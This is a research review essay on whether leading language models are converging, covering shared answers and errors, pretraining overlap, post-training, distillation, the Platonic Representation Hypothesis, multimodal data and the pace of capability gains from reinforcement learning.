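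Answer length could explain part of the gap between models and people, because the models' answers were about four times as long. Davey and colleagues checked this for single models by cutting answers to 500 characters, and the gap barely changed. They also confirmed the single-model result with other embeddings and with a count of shared letter sequences. But they did not repeat these checks for pairs of different models, which matter more for convergence. They tested only models whose parameters anyone can download, so the leading commercial systems may differ.

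*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models without embeddings, by asking them for single words and counting exact matches. It gave 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and repeated each request eight times per model. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

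For 20 of these categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with those people gave in a psychology study. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their responses, while the people's most common answer made up 36% of theirs. When asked for a tree, the models answered oak 95% of the time and the people 31%. One exception was countries, where two-thirds of the people named their own country, the United States, which the models almost never named.

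Counting eight answers from each model mixes repetition by one model with agreement between models. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data. The most common answer then got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The comparison is still rough. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first item on each list. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

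Together, the two comparisons make it unlikely that models' answers are alike only because people's are. The size of the gap between models and people depends heavily on the task. Models' answers are much more uniform than people's when the task is to name a tree, and moderately more uniform when it is to answer ordinary requests at length.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Two models that both name an oak are both right, and neither has revealed much about what it knows. Wrong answers are more informative. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the questions that both models in a pair had answered incorrectly and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who trained ensembles on scarce text.)

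| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company and, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, when they had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these shared characteristics. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a link between the models.

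Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose models that get a question wrong choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two unrelated models that are both wrong will then agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Much of the 60% agreement could therefore come from tempting options, though an option may be tempting because the models were trained on web pages containing the same mistake.

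Accuracy complicates the comparison too. Two very accurate models must agree on most questions, since both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what one would expect from accuracy alone:

adjusted similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

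If two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%. They choose the same wrong option on a third of that 1%, so their expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their agreement is 8.7 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18.7, which gives a score of 0.46.

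| Accuracy of each model | Expected agreement | Observed agreement | Adjusted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 0 |
| 90% | 81.3% | 90% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 64% | 0.46 |

The last two pairs are equally similar on this measure, although one pair agrees far more often. The full measure also accounts for confidence. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, the full measure counts the models as agreeing about half the time, while a comparison of their top choices would record complete disagreement.

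Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Adjusted similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this trend. Suppose that five of 100 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Models that know the real answers will all give the same answers to those five and be marked wrong. Those five are a tenth of the errors for a model marked wrong on 50 questions, but half for a model marked wrong on ten. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main cause of the trend, but this finding doesn't rule out a contribution from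 errors in the key.

### Newer evidence on errors

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, better account for tempting wrong answers. They tested 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok, on ten sets of questions, and each model answered every question five times. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each question's wrong answers. They then applied the same kind of adjustment as Goel and colleagues.

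The models still shared some errors, with adjusted scores of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose open-ended answers were most alike in meaning scored about the same as pairs whose answers were least alike. So, at least for these models, similar open-ended answers were a poor predictor of similar mistakes.

Tieman and Markou had more success with a measure based on file compression, which relies on the fact that two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. After allowing for how often each character occurs, they found an average score of 0.17 for the pairs of models that shared the most patterns and 0.09 for those that shared the fewest. The link was modest but in the same direction on all ten sets of questions, and it was among the strongest on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Pairs of models also varied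 widely on that set. In four pairs chosen to span the range, the models gave the same wrong answer in 2% to 47% of the comparisons in which at least one of them was wrong.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise" and cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

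The high correlation is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the outcome enters every model's error. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two programs that each independently pick a random number between 0 and 1 will both tend to be too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. If half the answers are yes, the outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to both programs' errors and each program's guesses add 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. That is almost as high as the correlation among the three models. Comparing forecasts separately for questions that ended in yes and in no would remove this effect. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. The models are old by the standards of late 2026.

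Shared errors can distort measurements of progress when developers use one model to grade another. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's received higher scores, even after adjusting for accuracy. If models are growing more alike, some of the improvement in scores given by other models may therefore not reflect better answers.

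### Differences between models

The same studies contain evidence that models remain distinguishable. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers from the 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike, which came from about eight models on average. Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign of convergence, because the 50 answers would all come from one model if every model wrote in its own way. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the answers would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model had written them. Eight is closer to one than to 22, though nobody has established what number to expect from 25 independent writers.

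Parikh's census scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given the answers of all the others. Scores are in bits, and each additional bit means the answers are half as likely. Excluding one extreme case, the scores range from 1.00 to 3.68 bits, so the most unusual of the remaining models gives answers that are about one-sixth as likely as those of the most conventional one. Some differences are stable preferences. For example, Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight of its answers about cheese, while most models said cheddar.

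Models from the same family also share rare answers. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match in the census was a model from the same family, compared with about 43 expected if only their general tendency to avoid common answers had mattered. Parikh cites other recent work that could identify known model families from one-word answers to trivial questions. Individual pairs of models are much harder to identify, and none of the 5,460 pairs stood out in the census's strictest test, which had little power to detect a link from so few rare answers.

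In the census, successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional. DeepSeek's models showed no steady direction, and Claude's became more conventional until the fifth generation, when several releases moved away from the common answers. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones, there was no clear trend across the six families. Leading models give many similar answers, but it is not established that they are all becoming more alike.

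### What the similarity implies about data

Similar answers don't prove that models learned from similar data, since two models trained on different books could both name an oak when asked for a tree. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share the same original pretraining, but their most frequent answers in the census differed in 40 of the 96 categories because of their later training.

Models have learned more than their shared answers show. Only three of their 828 answers about fruit were "orange", although 14% of people gave it as their first answer and the models have certainly learned about oranges. When Parikh asked an earlier group of 44 models for any fruit, they named four different ones. They named 12 when asked for an unusual fruit, though 44% of those answers were durian. The lack of variety may therefore come from how models select an answer, which more training text might do little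 to change.

A shared mistake is closer to evidence of a data shortage, because both models failed to learn something. Suppose both give the wrong soaking time for chickpeas. If their training text never included the right time, one good page could help both, but if it did and both models reasoned badly, more text of the same kind might not help. The rate of agreement can be the same in either case, so it can't show that more data would be useless. None of these studies tested this by giving a leading model more data.

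In a smaller experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers in 15 language tasks, using 12 pairs of models with at most 9 billion parameters each. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the pair's mistakes had been less similar before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. The weaker model apparently supplied knowledge that the stronger one lacked. If the same holds for leading models, they will gain less from training on one another's output as their mistakes become more alike.

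## Why leading models resemble one another

Convergence among leading models can show that training data no longer limits progress only if the models are alike mainly because each has separately learned an accurate picture of the world. Shared pretraining text, similar post-training and copying could also explain the resemblance, and researchers have tested some of these explanations directly.

### Shared pretraining text

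The most direct test of whether shared text makes models alike is to change only the text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) did this with small models, and also varied the other parts of training. It used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

For each checkpoint, the researchers plotted its loss on general web text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Checkpoints from the same kind of training lie along a curve, since a model that gets better at predicting web text usually gets better at predicting the answers too. The researchers then changed an ingredient of the training and trained new models from scratch. If the new checkpoints formed a new curve instead of lying on the old one, the change had affected which abilities come with a given level of general skill.

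Changing the pretraining text moved the curve a long way, while changing the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) or the architecture (the model's internal design) moved it only slightly. Model size, how much text the model could read at once, and the optimisation settings made almost no difference.

The table gives average losses on the test answers for two very different designs after training on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back over all of it.

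| Pretraining text | Llama, 417 million parameters | Mamba, 421 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Changing the design moved the loss by at most 0.16, while changing the training text moved it by up to 0.87. The text also affected what the models were good at. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value, had by far the lowest loss on MMLU's exam-like questions. Those trained on C4, a more general web collection, had the lowest loss on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations.

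Companies that train differently designed models on similar text should therefore get models with similar strengths. Mayilvahanan and colleagues do not establish whether such models also give similar answers or encode information in similar ways. Llama and Mamba followed the same curve even when the models were small and had been trained on little text, so similar strengths are not evidence that models have had enough data.

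Little is known about how much training text the leading developers share. The overlap is documented for some open models. Several families were trained on the Pile, and most of Motif 3's text came from Nvidia's public collection. Closed developers rarely publish even the size of their datasets. Jiang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models and some of Alibaba's Qwen models gave answers unusually close to those of other companies' models. They suggested that shared data pipelines or contamination by model-written text might explain this, but could not identify the cause because the training details are secret.

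If two developers each picked 33 trillion distinct tokens at random from the estimated 75 to 100 trillion that are good enough to use, they would have roughly 33% to 44% of their text in common. The true overlap could be higher because developers filter the web for similar qualities, or lower if much of their text is private or synthetic.

### What post-training adds

Many researchers blame post-training for models' uniform answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, by Fortier, Chen and West, tested this on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models were trained first on example replies, then on ranked answers, and finally with rewards for correct answers. The researchers gave the version saved after each stage the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, and measured how similar its answers to the same request were to one another.

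After the first stage, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and the later stages raised it only modestly. Largely the same requests produced the most uniform answers at each stage. The later stages, in which the model learns from rankings and rewards, therefore can't be the main source of the uniformity. But the first stage might create it or bring out preferences the model had acquired in pretraining.

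To separate these possibilities, Fortier and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained. They trained it on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When asked for metaphors on those topics, the model favoured one image each for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, but its answers about hope varied more. The new examples taught it the format of a metaphor but contained none of these favoured images, so the preferences probably came from pretraining.

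The next experiment gave the model one example metaphor for each topic. The example's image appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers when the model already favoured it, but in 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth choice. The model did not adopt metaphors that it didn't already use, and after an example comparing time to a sandwich, it still usually compared time to a river.

The paper's follow-up experiment shows that its abstract goes too far in concluding that post-training can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor for time, less than 1% of the training examples, were enough to make the model use it. Commercial post-training can involve millions of examples, so it has many opportunities to introduce new habits. It seems to have done so in the two DeepSeek models that share their pretraining but favour different words in Parikh's census.

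Pretraining alone can still produce strong preferences. Fortier and colleagues asked three models without post-training to complete metaphors. Given a plain prompt, the models gave varied answers, comparing time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When a cheerful, chatbot-style greeting came before the same prompt, each model favoured particular answers.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
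|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Models from three developers agreed on two of the five topics and nearly agreed on a third. Shared training text is a plausible reason, but the mechanism is unclear. In a preliminary analysis, word frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which answer a model would favour. Some of the agreement may also come from the output of earlier chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting because its pretraining text contained more chatbot-like material.

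The base models could produce many metaphors and produced a narrower range only when the prompt suggested a chatbot. Uniform answers like these could therefore occur whether training data is scarce or abundant.

### Training on a rival's answers

In strict distillation, the new model learns to match the probabilities that the older model assigns to every possible next token. A developer using a rival's model as an ordinary customer usually receives only text, so it has to train its own model to predict the replies token by token. If the replies give the wrong soaking time for chickpeas, the new model will tend to learn that mistake along with the style, even if it was never trained on the recipes behind it.

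Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained on Claude's outputs. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its accusation is weaker evidence than an independent finding would be. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, which one commentator it cites thinks could meaningfully improve post-training.

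Far less text may be enough to distil a model. Epoch AI says distilling DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 can take about 4 billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. The table compares R1 with smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's outputs. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests difficult science. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
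|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched R1 on MATH but fell far behind on GPQA. Estimates suggest that without distillation, the Qwen models would have needed several times more pretraining compute to reach their GPQA scores and at least hundreds of times more to reach their MATH scores. Epoch AI is suspicious of such large differences because a developer can tune a model to a particular test.

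Broader comparisons suggest that distillation reduces the resources needed severalfold. The open model OLMo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, though other improvements may account for part of this. GPT-5 plausibly has several times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, yet human voters preferred it only about 56% of the time.

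Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this patchy evidence that copying can shrink a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but probably cannot close it. Distilled models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge, the leading companies can withhold their best models, and a follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to develop broad reasoning skills. Followers also copy methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months.

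Copying explains the resemblance between followers and leaders better than the resemblance among the leaders themselves, although leading developers may also train on one another's output found on the web or use similar models to generate synthetic text. Copying also weakens the case that data is plentiful. If a few billion well-chosen tokens can greatly improve a model already trained on trillions, the model was still short of good examples.

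### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The remaining explanation is that models become alike because they are all learning about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that models trained on different data, including different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical description of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this comparison, text and images are the shadows, and models learn about the objects that cast them.

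Huh and colleagues tested whether models trained only on text encode things in the same way as models trained only on images. They gave images from Wikipedia to an image model and the captions to a language model, then compared the nearest neighbours of each item, meaning an image and its caption, in the two models. For a photograph of lentil soup, for example, they would list the ten photographs with the closest encodings in the image model and the ten captions with the closest encodings to its caption in the language model. If two items appear in both lists, the score for the soup is 0.2. The overall score is the average for all items. With the usual set of 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

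The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its encodings matched those of the image models. Among 78 image models, those that could do more tasks also had encodings more similar to one another. But the match between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes for convergence. One is that the more tasks a model has to handle, the fewer encodings work for all of them. A model that only has to tell soups from salads could encode lentils in many ways, but one that also has to predict their price, cooking time and protein content has fewer options. The other two are that larger models are more likely to be able to represent the best encoding, and that training tends to favour simple solutions, more strongly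 as models grow.

A mathematical argument shows why text and images might lead to the same encoding. For one family of learners, which judge whether two things belong together, training leads to a similarity of

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant. P(a) and P(b) are how often a and b occur, and P(a, b) is how often they occur together. If lentils appear in 4% of dishes, onions in 25% and both in 2%, the ratio is 0.02/(0.04 × 0.25), or 2, so the two occur together twice as often as they would by chance. Photographs of the same dishes would give the same ratio as written recipes, and therefore the same similarity.

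The argument strictly holds only if every event corresponds to exactly one image and one description. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is often not met. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture cannot easily express a belief in freedom of speech.

If text and images are evidence about the same reality, as the hypothesis holds, a developer can use images to train a better language model. Huh and colleagues suggest that a pixel should be worth a certain number of words as training data. The world has a vast supply of images and video, so this is the strongest reason to think convergence could ease the data shortage.

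The hypothesis can also support the opposite conclusion. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that some proponents of text-only training have taken it to mean that images are unnecessary, since text leads to the same encoding. Images that lead to exactly the same encoding would help by adding more examples of what text already describes. Images can teach a skill that text leaves out only if they contain different information, and then the hypothesis gives no reason to expect full convergence.

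### How much do the encodings agree?

Wide and deep models can look more alike than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many measures of similarity rise when encodings contain more numbers, even if the encodings are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

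To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions and recalculated the scores to see how high they could get by chance. They then rescaled the original scores, much as Goel and colleagues adjusted agreement between models, setting zero at a threshold that shuffled pairs exceed at most 5% of the time. With a threshold of 0.20, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.10/0.80, or 0.125.

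Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models are converging on which things they represent as near one another, but not on the distances between them.

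Koepke and colleagues question even this narrower claim. In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, so the neighbours of a photograph of lentil soup may include a photograph of a quite different soup because the set contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the set to 15 million items, the agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the method did not cause the drop.

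Agreement between text and image models remained steady when the comparison always used the closest 1% of items. Both kinds of model therefore seem to group soups together, for example, but arrange them differently within the group. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. By contrast, six language models from different families arranged captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Language models thus have far more in common than a shared world alone seems to explain, and similar training text and designs are likely reasons.

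The link between convergence and ability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones had improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their agreement with image models had not increased as the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued on simpler language tests. The study used a fixed set of image models, so better image models might restore some of the trend, though four sizes of the main image model gave the same result.

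Researchers have not settled what full convergence would look like. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calls the idea underspecified.

### Whether images and video improve language ability

Developers can benefit from images even if models don't share an encoding, so whether training on images helps must be tested separately. Huh and colleagues cited a 2023 report from OpenAI that training on images improved performance on text. More recent experiments allow a closer comparison because they hold the amount of text fixed and vary the visual data.

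Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch on 520 billion text tokens, either alone or with another 520 billion tokens that included visual material. Adding video made the model slightly better at predicting unseen web text and slightly worse on a less familiar collection. Adding images with captions made text prediction worse, probably because captions differ from ordinary web text. The 2022 scaling-law constants imply that another 520 billion tokens of fresh text would lower the loss by about 0.04, so video did little harm but was a poor substitute for more text.

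Text improved performance on images more clearly than visual data improved performance on language. Tong and colleagues found that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data made models better at generating images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same for understanding images. With visual data fixed at 50 billion tokens, performance rose steadily as text increased from zero to 200 billion tokens. Text therefore helps make up for a shortage of visual data, but easing the shortage of text would require visual data to improve performance on language.

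Averages can hide gains on particular skills. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes models with 71 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on 250 billion text tokens plus up to 75 billion tokens that included images. The average score on 16 text tests hardly changed, but the models trained on images did much better at spatial reasoning, even on text-only questions, and their advantage grew with model size.

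*More Than Seeing* (2026) reports a similar pattern from matched training runs with and without visual content. The scaling laws for text and the average scores on 15 text tests were nearly identical. The models trained with visual content did better at coding, general understanding and commonsense reasoning, so they must have improved little or done worse on the other tests.

These results make it look unlikely, at least at this scale, that a given amount of image or video data can replace a fixed amount of text. Images and video do little to relieve a shortage of text, but they can cover things that text leaves out. A kitchen video, for example, constantly shows which pot is to the left of another, which recipes seldom mention. The benefit might be larger for a developer who has used up the available text and would otherwise train on the same pages again. It might also grow in commercial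 models, as the gains in spatial reasoning did in the small ones.

### What each cause implies about data

| Cause | What it explains best | What it implies about training data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pretraining text | Similar strengths and some common preferences | The models may share the same gaps, whether or not they have enough data overall |
| Similar post-training | Uniform style and repeated favourite answers | Very little, because the models may know far more than they choose to say |
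| Distillation | Followers that resemble leaders | The followers lacked useful examples that the leaders' outputs supplied |
| Learning about the same world | Broad agreement on what belongs together | Data has taught the main categories, but finer knowledge may still be missing |

The argument that convergence shows data is plentiful works only if the last cause dominates. The evidence supports that cause only for broad categories, where agreement is also easiest. Experiments better support shared text and post-training as causes of similar answers, though none can measure exactly how much each cause contributes to the similarity among commercial models.

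## Capability growth and spending on new data

The argument from convergence works only if models are both similar and improving. They are improving quickly, but the pace picked up around the time developers began adding a new kind of training data, and developers now spend billions of dollars a year on data.

### The pace of improvement

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so that people can compare models from different years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

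Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set new records. It shows the record rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning (RL). Among models without this training, the record rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Another Epoch AI calculation, which does not sort models by type, gives about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 since.

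The latest scores are close to the line. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, when the line was at about 165. Two models from November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index. For mid-November the line predicts 168, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. Anything from no gain to an eight-point gain over GPT-6 Astra would therefore fit the line, so a modest slowdown could go unnoticed for months.

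The acceleration in 2024 matters for the claim that data no longer limits progress, because developers added data from RL to their web text as well as using more compute. Models trained without RL data improved less than half as fast. Some of that difference has other causes, since reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question and the two trends cover mostly different years. Epoch AI checked four measures of capability and found the acceleration in the ECI and some of the others. Growth in one of the four, the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

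Benchmarks may also exaggerate the rise. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. They gave models some of Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked it as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six models, including the two that now top the index, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Easily graded tasks also suit RL, so the ECI may be rising fastest on the kinds of tasks for which new training data is easiest to make.

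### Gaps between developers

The gap between rival models measures how far apart developers are, so a narrow gap doesn't show that progress is stalling, though people sometimes read it that way. The table gives each developer's highest ECI score as of mid-August in two successive years, from Epoch AI's list of models.

| Developer | August 2025 | August 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18 |
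| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 12 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 157.3 | 17 |
| Google | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 12 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 155.2 | 13 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22 |

The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring developers shrank from 17 points to 7, mostly because Meta caught up. Excluding Meta, it shrank only from 9 to 7. All eight developers improved, and the top score rose by more than 12 points. Individual scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the order of the bottom six in 2026 means little.

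In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found a lag of three months and about 7 points. The lag in months is shorter than the lag in points would suggest, since the record score usually takes almost seven months to rise by 8 points.

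One reason is that a lag measured in months can leave out the newest closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts back from the release of an open model to the first closed model that scored at least as high. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 was already nine points further ahead.

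By the same method, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 lagged closed models by 4.4 months on the ECI. It scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed. Kimi K3 was then about 5 points behind the best closed model, and almost 9 points behind after GPT-6 Astra's release in September. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

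The gap between the leading models and their followers has varied between roughly 5 and 9 points while both groups improved. If the leaders had stopped at a shared limit, the gap would have closed as the followers reached it. Followers can avoid falling further behind partly by training on the leaders' outputs, so their progress is weak evidence about how much data a leader needs.

The gap between the leading models also depends on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that at a slightly lower effort setting, Fable ties with the other top models at 62. The models are further apart on a harder test of 206 expert tasks in 11 fields. *Evaluating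 Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The best score was 12% when the benchmark came out at the beginning of the month.

### How reinforcement learning makes data

RL turns compute into training data by having a model attempt tasks that a checker, usually a program, can score.

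Suppose the model is asked how many grams of lentils 14 people need if a recipe for four uses 300 grams. It tries eight times, with some randomness in each attempt, and gets the right answer, 1,050 grams, twice. The checker gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average reward is 0.25.

In one common method, the training procedure then compares each attempt's score with the average. The two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below it. Without needing a person to write out a solution, the procedure makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable and, to a lesser degree, those in the failed attempts less probable.

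A simplified model that chooses between one right method and one wrong method shows how the learning proceeds. If p is the probability of choosing the right one, each round of training changes it by

change in ln[p / (1 − p)] = step size × p × (1 − p)

With a step size of 4, the probability rises from 25% to 41%, then to 65%, 82% and 89%. The quantity p × (1 − p) is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, so a task is useful only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The next table applies this to groups of eight attempts.

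| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups of eight with both successes and failures | Average number of attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 100 |
| 25% | 90% | 4 |
| 50% | 99% | 2 |
| 99% | 7.7% | About 1 |

The last column shows how many tokens a model writes, on average, to produce one correct solution that can serve as a training example. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs 40,000 tokens per correct solution, while one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs 10 million. Once a model solves a task reliably, it learns little more from that task, and the developer has to find a harder one.

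### Why code and mathematics came first

Answers in programming and mathematics are easy to check, because a program can be run against tests and a numerical answer can be compared with a known one. Both subjects also started with a large stock of material. lvwerra counts 28 million public software projects, with more than a billion recorded changes and 500 million accepted proposals for changes every year. Each fixed bug can become a task, with the project's existing tests used to check the answer. A model can also write more tests, which is usually easier than fixing the bug. In mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen team reported collecting up to a trillion tokens, some of them synthetic.

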